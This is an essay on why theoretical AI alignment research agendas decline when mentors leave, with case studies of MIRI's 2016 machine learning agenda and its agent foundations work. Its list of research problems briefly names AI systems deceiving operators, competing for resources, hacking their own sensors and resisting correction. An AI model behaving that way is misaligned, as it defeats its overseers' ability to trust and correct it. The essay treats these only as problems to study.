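# When AI alignment research agendas decline for lack of mentors

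## How a research agenda gains and loses the people who can teach it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including systems that become more capable than the people supervising them. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a language model, test its behaviour and examine what happens inside it. A smaller part is theoretical and uses definitions, proofs and thought experiments to study what a capable system would do. Some of this theoretical work has only a handful of people, occasionally one, who know it well enough to teach it. When they leave, the work may stop, and it is often hard to tell afterwards whether it stopped because nobody could teach it or because it was not making progress.

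A research agenda is a set of linked questions with a shared method and a shared reason for thinking that the answers would help make AI safe. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) sorted a year of the field's output into about 70 agendas, which vary widely in size. It puts more than 500 full-time people on "iterative alignment", the adjusting of a model by optimising its outputs, which most large AI companies do. By contrast, Alex Altair's group averaged two people in 2024, according to his correction to its entry in the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. His group works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason, decide and trust other agents.

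Arb Research's *Methodology* counts work as one agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The sociological criterion is fine for a survey but awkward for explaining decline, because an agenda defined as the group around its leader ends by definition when the leader goes. Defining an agenda by its questions, method and rationale lets us ask whether someone else could have continued it.

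A mentor is a researcher experienced enough in an agenda to choose problems for a newcomer and judge the results. A successor is someone trained in the agenda who can set its direction and mentor others without the original leaders. A person can contribute good work to an agenda for years without becoming either.

### What a mentor does

Mentors spend few hours a week with each newcomer. MATS, a fellowship programme that places newcomers with alignment mentors for about ten to twelve weeks, says its mentors guide projects, give feedback and shape each fellow's growth as a researcher. According to its *Summer 2026* page, fellows can expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. Abram Demski, who takes fellows in agent foundations, by default offers each fellow an hour alone with him and a two-hour group meeting, and aims to settle the topic by week two. At the Alignment Research Center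 (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual, and a typical fellow also spends about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

Mentors spend most of their time on questions of judgment, beginning with which problem to choose. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises*, suggests that newcomers write down a list of research ideas and have a mentor they respect rate each one. He concedes that a rating is worse evidence than trying the idea, but a newcomer can collect many ratings in the time one project takes. Newcomers without a mentor can write the list but can't get it rated this way.

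*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* (Mark Xu, 2022) gives a small example of a dead end. Suppose two cameras watch a diamond, and each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has hacked that camera. Write d for "the diamond is there" and h₁ and h₂ for the two hacks. The first camera shows a diamond when d OR h₁ is true, and the second when d OR h₂ is true. The aim is to make an AI that knows the facts report d, rather than just report that both cameras show a diamond, which would also be true after two hacks. If a single hack, h, controls both cameras, both formulas become d OR h. Since d and h play the same part in them, no rule that uses only the formulas can tell the diamond from the hack.

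A newcomer who gets this far has a small impossibility result and must decide what it is worth. Perhaps the approach is hopeless. Perhaps the toy model lacks some structure that real systems have, which is the question Xu goes on to ask. A mentor who has met the same symmetry before may be able to say which is likelier in ten minutes, while a newcomer working alone could lose a summer to it. (Xu's own habit is to start worrying after about three days on one step in isolation.)

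Half-finished proofs need the same kind of judgment. Xu quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how solutions to major problems develop. In Tao's account, someone solves a toy case with a method, extends it to a few more cases, and only later notices that the method relied on a property all those cases happened to share, after which counterexamples appear. A newcomer's incomplete proof may be at this stage. The missing step may be routine or it may contain the whole difficulty, and the two look much alike on paper.

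A newcomer doing experiments can often discover without a mentor that an idea is wrong, because the model usually fails to behave as predicted. Xu agrees that poor feedback from the real world makes theory harder than experiment, but he thinks that counterexamples and toy cases supply enough feedback for steady progress. He is probably right about errors, since a counterexample shows a newcomer that a claim is false. But it doesn't show whether a true claim was worth proving. Judging that takes philosophical as well as mathematical skill, according to Demski's advice to applicants. He rates fit as roughly the product of the two, and warns that a strong mathematician with no philosophy may struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. Experiments don't settle importance either, since one can run a clean experiment on a pointless question, but a theorist without a mentor has fewer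 chances to discover that mistake.

### Tacit knowledge

Part of what a mentor knows is hard for a newcomer to learn from papers, because it is tacit knowledge, know-how that people pass on by working together. The standard example is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed British laboratories as they tried to build a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members at length. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried.

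Years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A*, he explained one of the causes. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. Because the capacitor is big and heavy, people working from the diagram naturally put it on the bench. This made the connecting lead too long and its inductance too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode.

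Some of the failure came from competition between the laboratories rather than from tacit knowledge. One of the Canadian scientists told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. But frankness did not solve the problem, because the people who had built the lasers did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave another the equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which the recipients could not do. Yet a British group filed its electrodes roughly by hand, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

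Secondhand teaching did not work either. Collins heard of two cases where the teacher was fully informed about the laser but had no experience of making one, and both ended in failure. If research agendas work the same way, someone who has read widely about an agenda but never worked on it cannot mentor others in it.

It is less certain that theory works the same way. Collins argued that it does, but he chose to study experimenters because their know-how is visible, and he admitted that he did not know how to study theorists directly. Theory also differs from experiment because a finished proof is all on the page, and any competent reader can check it. But the proof usually leaves out why its author wanted the theorem and which formulations they dropped. The case for tacit knowledge in alignment theory is therefore an extrapolation, and it is stronger for choosing problems than for checking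 answers.

### The replacement condition

If only mentors can make mentors, an agenda behaves a little like a small population. Suppose each mentor trains m newcomers a year. A share r of the newcomers stay on the agenda, a share p of those who stay become mentors, and a share q of the existing mentors leave each year. Setting aside the time that training takes, the agenda keeps its size only if

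m × r × p ≥ q

The left side is the number of new mentors that one mentor produces in a year, and the right side is the chance that this mentor leaves in the same year. Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, look at universities in this way, since professors train PhD students and some of those students become professors. They borrow from epidemiology the basic reproductive number, R₀, which for a disease is the number of new cases that one case causes. They were worried about a surplus of graduates, but the same arithmetic applies to a shortage. Here R₀ is the number of new mentors that one mentor produces over a whole career on the agenda, which equals m × r × p divided by q, and the agenda shrinks if it is below one.

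An agenda with four mentors might have m = 2, r = 0.15, p = 0.25 and q = 0.15, though these values are illustrative and not based on data. Each year the four mentors train eight newcomers, of whom an average of 1.2 stay and 0.3 become mentors, while 0.6 mentors leave, so R₀ is 0.5. At these rates the number of mentors halves in about nine years, slowly enough that the decline could go unnoticed in any given year.

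Doubling m, r or p would restore the balance, as would halving q. In practice, m is probably the hardest to raise, because the people who would do the extra teaching are already scarce. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS heard that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality suffers. If p falls in proportion as m rises, the agenda gains nothing.

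Averages are also misleading when the numbers are this small. If departures are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the four mentors leaves within a year (1 − 0.85⁴), and a lone mentor has a 56% chance of leaving within five years (1 − 0.85⁵). There is about a 74% chance that a given year's eight newcomers produce no new mentor. Even an agenda that meets the condition exactly can therefore lose all its mentors through a run of bad luck that would barely affect a field with hundreds of them. It would then have nobody to train new ones.

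The formula's most obvious omission is the time it takes to train a mentor. This delay does not change the break-even point, but it makes gaps in training dangerous. If a newcomer needs five years to become a mentor and nobody is in training, four mentors will fall to fewer than two, on average, before the first successor is ready. Identifying successors also takes time. Organisations told MATS that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

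Mentors' departures are also often not independent. With q at 0.15, the chance that all four mentors leave in the same year by coincidence is about 1 in 2,000. If all four work for one institution, and there is a 5% chance each year that it closes the team, the chance that they all leave in the same year is at least 1 in 20. For a small agenda based at one institution, this shared risk may matter more than anything in the formula.

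The example also leaves out people who become mentors without having had a mentor in the agenda, and this omission makes the decline look faster than it would be. An agenda's founder is one such person, and a mathematician from a neighbouring subject might occasionally be another. The agenda in the example would hold steady if one such person joined about every three years.

### Four explanations for a decline

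The condition can fail for different reasons, and a falling number of mentors looks the same from outside whichever reason applies. Four explanations cover most of the possibilities, and each would leave different evidence: too few mentors, a judgment against the work's merit, too little money, and too few interested newcomers.

If an agenda is declining for lack of mentors, willing and capable newcomers with funding should be getting turned away, and the agenda should recover when a mentor arrives. Rejections alone are weak evidence, because people are turned away from thriving agendas too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, from its author's unpublished research, that many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, although the author expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. Someone who applies to six programmes can also be counted six times in these figures.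 A rejection supports the mentor explanation only if the applicant would have got a place with one more mentor. Recovery after a mentor arrives is better evidence, since it comes closest to an experiment. The MATS interviews support the general idea that supervision can be scarce even where money is not, but they combine impressions from across the field, so they don't show that any particular theoretical agenda declined for lack of mentors.

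If researchers are leaving an agenda because they doubt its merit, the people who could mentor in it should still be around and able to get funding, but choosing to work on something else. They may think the agenda is confused, or they may think its questions are good but the answers will probably come too late to be useful. Both are judgments about the agenda's merit, and either could be mistaken.

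If an agenda is declining for lack of money, there should still be mentors who want to continue and newcomers who want to join, but no salaries for either. If the same people resume the same work when a new grant arrives, money was the constraint. If nobody accepts the funding, the cause was something else.

If too few people are interested in an agenda, we would expect unfilled places, where a mentor has time and a budget but cannot find enough people to take on. But places can also stay empty because too few applicants are suitable. Demski's product of two skills is a demanding standard, and an agenda might attract plenty of applicants of whom almost none meet it. Publicity would not help such an agenda, because it already has enough interested people.

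The explanations can also cause one another. For example, a funder might decide that an agenda is unpromising and end its grant, the mentors take other jobs, and two years later a keen graduate finds nobody to work with. The graduate sees a shortage of mentors and the mentors remember a shortage of money, but both resulted from a judgment about merit by someone who may never have worked on the problem. The reverse can also happen, when a mentor with no colleagues or students makes slow progress and concludes that the idea was bad. The order of events is often better evidence than people's stated reasons, because someone who left for lack of pay or company may later say they left because they had carefully judged the work, and may believe it.

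## MIRI's machine learning agenda of 2016, which ended when its leaders left

In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that started the agent foundations agenda, launched a second agenda on machine learning and assigned half its research team to it. By July 2017 two of the agenda's three researchers had left MIRI and the third was working elsewhere. MIRI did little on the agenda after that. The agenda's leader had stopped working on it before she left, and she explained why in public, so the loss of mentors may not fully explain its decline.

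### Why MIRI started it

Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in August 2015. Around March 2016, when some other researchers were concluding that advanced AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, she came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning systems. She discussed this with colleagues, including MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and drew up a list of problems.

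MIRI's older agenda made no assumption about what advanced AI would look like. Taylor's agenda was about what would follow if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time were enough to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. MIRI (2016) announced the project in May and said that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch would spend most of their time on it for at least a year. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), all three had joined only in 2015.

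In July Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to notice when its training data leave the right answer open.
2. Robust human imitation: training a system to do what a trusted person would do, even on difficult tasks.
3. Informed oversight: training a system to act in ways that its overseer can assess accurately, for example by reporting what a story it wrote has copied.
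4. Generalizable environmental goals: giving a system goals about the world rather than about its sensors. (Mark Xu's diamond and hacked cameras are a case of this.)
5. Conservative concepts: teaching a system what a screwdriver is so that it doesn't make absurdly tiny ones.
6. Impact measures: discouraging large side effects.
7. Mild optimization: getting a system to stop once it has done well enough.
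8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

Taylor and colleagues wanted very strong guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. This made even the familiar-sounding problems hard.

### Two of the eight problems

Taylor and colleagues illustrate inductive ambiguity by retelling a parable about an army that trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks all happen to appear in sunny photographs and the American tanks in cloudy ones, so the network learns to sort by brightness. When shown an American tank in sunshine, it should detect that its training data support two different answers and request clarification.

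One existing method, "Knows What It Knows" learning, does this for simple cases. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a person. Because it asks only when hypotheses disagree, each question eliminates at least one. If it starts with n hypotheses and one of them is correct, it asks at most n − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer. If the only hypotheses are "brightness" and "type of tank", the label for one photo of an American tank in sunshine is enough to show which is correct.

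The argument fails if the correct rule is missing from the list, because the remaining rules may then all give the same wrong answer and the learner won't ask. Making the list longer causes a different problem. If ten yes-or-no features describe each photograph, there are 1,024 possible descriptions and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules for sorting them. If the learner starts with every rule, then for any description it has not yet seen, half the surviving rules give the label "Soviet" and half give "American". It has to ask about all 1,024, because the answer for one description doesn't help it predict the answer for another.

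The list of hypotheses must be short enough to allow generalisation and long enough to include the correct rule. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient algorithms only for simple kinds of hypothesis. One variant tolerates some cases where the correct rule is missing, but the number of questions it requires can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A successor would have had to judge which assumption to weaken, and would have wanted to know what had already failed. Taylor tried one approach with a junior colleague, Ryan Carey, and wrote it up in several posts. She later said in a single sentence, without much confidence, that it seemed to be a dead end. Her successor would have had to ask her for the details or work them out again.

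Research on mild optimization addresses the worry that a system told to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it has to become slightly more certain that it has made them. Having the system accept any plan with, say, a 99.9% chance of success might not solve the problem, because the first such plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible.

In 2015 Taylor had proposed an alternative, which she called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution over possible actions, ranks them by how well they would achieve the goal, and picks at random from the top 1%. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as before. If one in a million of the original actions would be disastrous, the quantilizer chooses a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 times. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action would choose a disastrous one every time if it scored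 highest. In general, picking from the top fraction q multiplies the risk by at most 1/q.

Choosing the distribution is difficult. Most ordinary human actions are safe, but perhaps only one in a billion would lead to a cure for cancer. To find one, the system would have to pick from roughly the top billionth, and a guarantee that risk increases at most a billionfold is no protection. A newcomer could check the 1/q argument in a few minutes, but deciding whether any distribution is both safe and useful for hard tasks, or whether to drop quantilizers altogether, takes the kind of judgment that newcomers learn from mentors. The obvious mentor was the person who had invented the method.

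### The departures

In September 2016 MIRI hired Carey to support Taylor, in a junior, fixed-term post of one or two years. MIRI held three workshops on the agenda that year, but progress was slow. It scores its progress in each research area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and it filed most of the machine learning work under error tolerance and value specification. It had predicted 3 for both areas in 2016 and gave itself 1 and 2. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Nate Soares, who set its strategy, predicted 1 for both in the coming year. He made that forecast in March, before Taylor and LaVictoire left. It reflected both how hard the work looked and how many hours researchers would spend on it, so readers can't tell how much of the low score came from doubts about the problems and how much from a shortage of people.

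Critch was probably the first to go. He took leave to help launch two other organisations, one of them the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. In a February 2017 résumé, Critch (2017) dated his MIRI job to 2015–2016 and listed himself at Berkeley from 2017, but his website gives 2017 as his last year at MIRI. He later became the Center's first research scientist, a move MIRI announced only in its *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018).

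MIRI announced in its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that four full-time researchers had joined: Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. It added that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat" to reflect these changes. At least three of the four worked mainly on agent foundations or closely related questions. MIRI described Benson-Tilsen's subject as the foundations of rational agency, and Demski and Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, later wrote an introduction to the older agenda's problems. Eisenstat had arrived by the spring, when he, Taylor and Garrabrant were studying how a general method of prediction might produce subagents with aims of their own. Taylor therefore worked with a possible successor for some months, but not on the machine learning agenda.

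By October 2016 MIRI had already signed up some researchers, including Demski, and its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, wanted the next couple to join the machine learning side. MIRI also had the money for more of them. It spent just under $2.1 million in 2017, against a central estimate of $2.25 million. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) attributes the largest deviation from the plan to the departure, on good terms, of the researchers on this agenda.

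### Taylor's reasons for stopping

Taylor explained her decision before MIRI announced the changes to its team on 4 July 2017. *June 2017 Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2017) had already listed her post among new research on 16 June. Taylor spoke only for herself, and LaVictoire and Critch may have viewed the agenda differently.

Her main reason was that the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and solutions seemed plausible. An existing method had a flaw that humans seemed to avoid, so a better method ought to exist. This reasoning was a poor guide to where anyone could make progress. Researchers in agent foundations had started with stronger intuitions that particular problems could be solved, and they had since got results on some of them.

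She also thought the agenda exposed the hardest parts of alignment more directly than other agendas did, because it tried to solve the whole problem for systems built with powerful machine learning. She had come to believe that some of the essential questions were philosophically confused, so trying to formalise current ideas about them would fail. These are all doubts about whether the work could succeed.

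Another reason was that the problems didn't suit Taylor. She strongly preferred theory to experiment, and pure theory was a poor fit because it was unclear what would count as a solution. She was not sure that the problem of environmental goals had a recognisable mathematical statement. A leader who preferred experiments might have found more to do. Taylor and colleagues had suggested testing mild optimization in simple video games with glitches that a clever system could exploit, and Carey had set up software for a project with LaVictoire.

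Taylor also kept finding other work that seemed more valuable, including logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that became one of MIRI's best-known results. She admitted that she had mostly done other things while officially in charge of the agenda, which made the official account somewhat misleading. In practice the project was short of staff, since half the team was supposed to be working on it, but she attributed the shortage to the difficulty of the problems.

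Her remaining reasons were more general. She had become wary of working within any fixed agenda and of choosing research partly because outsiders could understand it. She did not cite a lack of money or colleagues, and she still recommended the paper to newcomers.

In a later online discussion, a commenter called Max, who described the information as third-hand, gave a simpler explanation, that MIRI never did much on the agenda because the key researchers left. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed but gave a different reason. He wrote that MIRI's researchers still returned to the problems periodically but mostly had not found them tractable enough to deserve a heavy focus. MIRI had said much the same in 2018, while calling the problems highly important.

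### Where the problems went

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, also covered several of MIRI's eight problems, under other names, and concentrated on experiments with existing systems. In *New paper*, which introduced the July agenda, MIRI roughly matched impact measures with "avoiding negative side effects" and informed oversight with "scalable oversight".

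Work on impact measures continued elsewhere. One approach compares the future if the system carries out its plan with the future if it does nothing, and penalises the difference. This can go wrong when the task is meant to have lasting effects. For example, a system that builds a house could reduce its penalty by keeping the owner from moving in. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford reported that Stuart Armstrong was making progress on a paper on low-impact AI in the second quarter of 2017 (FHI 2017). Armstrong was continuing work he had begun before Taylor's agenda existed, so this is not evidence that the agenda had found a successor.

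MIRI also absorbed part of the agenda into agent foundations. Demski wrote about how to point a system at the right values, and a follow-up in early 2018 had "environmental goals" in its title. Carey published a critique of one proposal for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from operators. Taylor and colleagues had counted corrigibility as part of problem 8. Work on several of the questions therefore continued, but nobody was pursuing them together as groundwork for aligning machine learning systems.

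### Which explanation fits

Lack of money is the easiest explanation to rule out. MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. This included a gift of $1.01 million on 30 May, shortly before Taylor left, and the first instalment of a $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

MIRI won $75,000 for a corrigibility project with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, but could not fill the postdoctoral post in time and never ran the project. This is only slight evidence that too few newcomers wanted to work on the agenda, because it was a single vacancy with a deadline.

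A shortage of mentors explains less of the agenda's end than the departures suggest. Yudkowsky, one of the paper's four authors, stayed at MIRI, and MIRI was hiring. There is no sign that MIRI turned away anyone who wanted to work on the eight problems. Taylor had also mostly stopped working on them before she left, while she was still employed to lead the agenda.

The best-supported explanation is that Taylor and MIRI judged the problems important but not tractable. Taylor said so before MIRI announced her departure, and MIRI repeated it when it had plenty of money. But the judgment rested on a short trial. Three people each spending just over half their time on the agenda for a year would have given it more than a year and a half of full-time work, and it almost certainly received much less. Taylor's judgment was also partly about what pure theory could achieve, and MIRI had nobody trained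 to lead the agenda who might have tried a different method. Carey was in a junior post and had worked with her for at most ten months. The lack of a successor probably did not end the work, but it may be why nobody tested whether Taylor was right to stop.

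## Agent foundations at MIRI, 2013 to 2024

MIRI's older agenda, agent foundations, lasted seven years longer than Taylor's. Taylor had mostly stopped working on her problems before she left, but the agent foundations researchers wanted to continue working on theirs. MIRI parted with them in June 2024, although it had the money to keep them.

MIRI turned to technical research in 2013 and published its first agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the following year. In the *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the aim as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He used infinity as an example. At ten he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he understood it, because he had learned the better concepts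 that later mathematicians had found. He thought that words like "optimization" still lacked such concepts. MIRI's researchers did not expect their results to show anyone directly how to build a safe AI.

Anyone who wanted to join this work had to master logical induction and the problems of embedded agency.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematics. The claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7 is already either true or false as a matter of mathematics, so a reasoner who followed the theory perfectly would give it a probability of 1 or 0, even though nobody has calculated the digit. A sensible person would say one in ten. An AI system that reasons about its own program or another system's faces the same difficulty, because logic determines the answer but working it out may take too long.

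In 2016 Garrabrant, Taylor, Critch, Soares and Benson-Tilsen proposed treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day a theorem-prover produces more proofs, and traders buy and sell shares. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) and base their orders on past and present prices. A trader beats the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable method of setting prices that no such trader can beat.

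This requirement has many consequences. Suppose the market keeps pricing claims like the one about pi at 30 cents when one in ten is true. A trader who sells a share in each claim receives 30 cents and pays out 10 on average, for a profit of about $200 over a thousand claims. If the trader keeps its stakes small enough to limit its losses, and the claims are eventually settled, its profit grows without limit. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the inductor's prices for such claims must approach 10 cents. By similar arguments, the inductor learns to price theorems that follow a simple pattern highly before the theorem-prover reaches them.

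Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the requirement. It simulates a growing list of traders, limits each one's budget, adds up their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined orders can make almost no profit. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the traders want to buy and lowers the price of whatever they want to sell. A set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if the orders vary continuously with the prices. A newcomer had to be comfortable with such arguments to follow the proof, let alone adapt it.

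The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a logical inductor can be badly wrong about any particular claim at a given time. And it doesn't solve the problem of making decisions. Suppose a robot uses a logical inductor to predict what would happen if it crossed a bridge. Traders can bet on the outcome, but if the robot stays where it is, the bets are cancelled and nobody loses money for a bad prediction. If the market price wrongly implies that the bridge would collapse, the robot may not cross, and the price then goes uncorrected.

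The result excited Soares because it gave a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, when a few years earlier nobody could write one down. He called it a clue rather than a full answer, and noted that machine learning researchers had no use for it.

It was also hard to know which lesson to draw from it. Researchers had looked beyond Bayesian reasoning, which starts from prior probabilities and updates them on evidence, partly because it seemed open to trolling. Someone who chose which proofs to show a Bayesian reasoner could push its confidence in a claim up and down indefinitely. Then Sam Eisenstat found a prior that resists this, which removed one of the reasons for seeking an alternative. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen later made a Bayesian version of logical induction, in which the prior regularly defers to a logical inductor's beliefs. In its review of 2018,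 MIRI called this solution "arguably cheating" and added that it might have no new advantages. A newcomer who had read only the 2016 paper could easily have concluded that the Bayesian approach was hopeless. Researchers at MIRI knew otherwise, but at that point nobody had written up the Bayesian version.

### Embedded agency

Most theories of AI treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, sees it through a screen and acts on it through a controller. A real AI system is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, runs on hardware that other things can alter, and may have to reason about itself. Garrabrant and Demski called this situation embedded agency and, in a 2018 introduction, presented MIRI's research problems as four views of it: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. MIRI's *2018 research plans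 and predictions* (2018) lists the same four areas.

In one problem from decision theory, a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it decides by searching for proofs of what would follow from each choice. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true, so if the program will take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. If the program finds a proof of that statement before it finds one that favors the $10, it takes the $5, which makes the statement true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that such a proof exists for some natural program designs, so a program can take the smaller note without any error in its reasoning. MIRI's researchers concluded that they lacked a good account of what "if I did otherwise" should mean to an agent that can read its own code.

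Embedded world-models are a problem because an agent smaller than the world cannot hold a complete description of it. The hypotheses it considers therefore don't include the correct one, which is also why "Knows What It Knows" learning fails.

Robust delegation is about trusting something more capable than yourself, including a system you have built or your future self. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the successor has to use a weaker system than its builder, and the successor's successor a weaker one still. MIRI calls the search for ways around this the tiling problem, because the aim is for each agent to pass its good properties on to the next, like a repeating tile.

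Subsystem alignment is the problem of preventing a search for good solutions from producing a part with aims of its own. Soares's example is evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who use birth control.

The introduction set out the four problems clearly but did not solve them, though later work made progress on parts of each. Eisenstat proved a version of tiling for agents that use logical induction. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its most interesting public work that year was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's work on reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and environment as depending on how one divides up a situation. MIRI valued new frameworks like these because it thought the wrong way of looking at a problem often held up research. This also makes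 the agenda hard to teach, since students need someone with experience to say whether Cartesian frames are a better starting point than the framework they replace.

### How MIRI trained people

MIRI had several ways to find and prepare such students. Local reading groups called MIRIx met to work on the problems. A research guide listed what to study, and in 2018 Garrabrant added a set of fixed point exercises. The main event was a summer fellows programme run with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. It lasted two and a half weeks in 2018. The programme had 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so the share it could accept fell from about 40% to under 18%.

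MIRI also hosted nine research interns in 2018, for about two and a half months each, at a cost of roughly $170,000. It wanted to hire three of them and had made formal offers to two. Eight shorter workshops for programmers, which required no knowledge of alignment, led to one full-time hire and four internships. MIRI thought that about ten more participants had good prospects of joining within a year.

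These are respectable numbers, but much of the recruitment was for work outside agent foundations. In 2017 MIRI had also begun experimental projects that it called its new research directions. These involved writing software to test ideas and looking for new foundations for optimization that would be easier to understand than today's machine learning. Soares explained that MIRI could use many good engineers on these projects, whereas it had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician. It had also required new hires to share its research taste very closely.

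MIRI aimed to hire ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, mainly for the new directions. It had hired two when it launched its fundraiser in November 2018, and added a third, the programmer Edward Kmett, within days (MIRI 2018). The total was still three in its review the following year, when MIRI expected to reach six to eight by the end of 2019. It was hiring for agent foundations "at a much slower pace", mostly from people it had got to know through online forums, the reading groups, visits and the summer programme.

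So the ten-person goal is weak evidence of whether agent foundations was producing successors. A few careers are slightly better evidence. Appel was a contractor and summer intern in 2018 and by 2020 had developed a new framework with Kosoy. Evan Hubinger was an intern in 2018, and only two years later he was at MIRI mentoring Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, who later wrote about doing theoretical research. But most of the work Hubinger highlighted from 2020 was on proposals for aligning systems built with machine learning, so under the replacement condition he counts as a new mentor for another agenda. Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat, the people most associated with agent foundations at MIRI, had all been there since 2017 or earlier.

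### The decision not to publish by default

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

One reason was the fear of helping people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that rounding errors never exceed what the user assumed. It makes computation safer but no faster, and MIRI would gladly publish alignment ideas of that sort. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though someone can build an image classifier today with little thought for it. An insight about alignment might resemble either, and it could take years to find out which.

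MIRI's researchers also reported that the worry itself was holding them back. They said they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and could think more freely at closed retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. MIRI also wanted to spend its time on research rather than exposition, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from early, half-confused thoughts. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why MIRI had written them. He took some of the blame, because his own academic papers poorly explained what he had been confused about.

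This is good evidence that tacit knowledge matters in theoretical research too, but it supports two opposite policies. If papers teach so little, one could conclude either that withholding them does little harm, or that MIRI should have put more effort into explaining its agenda, since otherwise only people in the building could learn it.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would have fewer chances to try out collaborators, and so would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers. It would get less feedback from visitors and less money from donors, who would see less of its work. Soares said MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment.

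The public record did become thinner. On MIRI's yearly five-point scale of progress, which reflects its most important results, Soares and Garrabrant gave these ratings:

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models (includes logical induction) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings leave out work that MIRI did not expect to make public, and Garrabrant had expected to publish more in 2018 than he did. The drop from 2017 to 2018 therefore partly reflects secrecy and may not reflect slower research. MIRI also stopped making these forecasts because it could no longer predict what it would disclose. In 2018, Soares announced that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem and that the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but a year later MIRI was still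 calling it forthcoming. In the meantime, a student outside MIRI who chose to work on tiling would have been working on a problem that was already solved, with no way to see the solution.

Abram Demski (2024) wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after he lost his job. He said that highly secretive work had left him feeling burned out. There was always an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers found something good enough, but he never knew quite what. He thought secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, though some of his colleagues disagreed. He still thought secrecy was right for some work, chiefly research that could make AI more dangerous.

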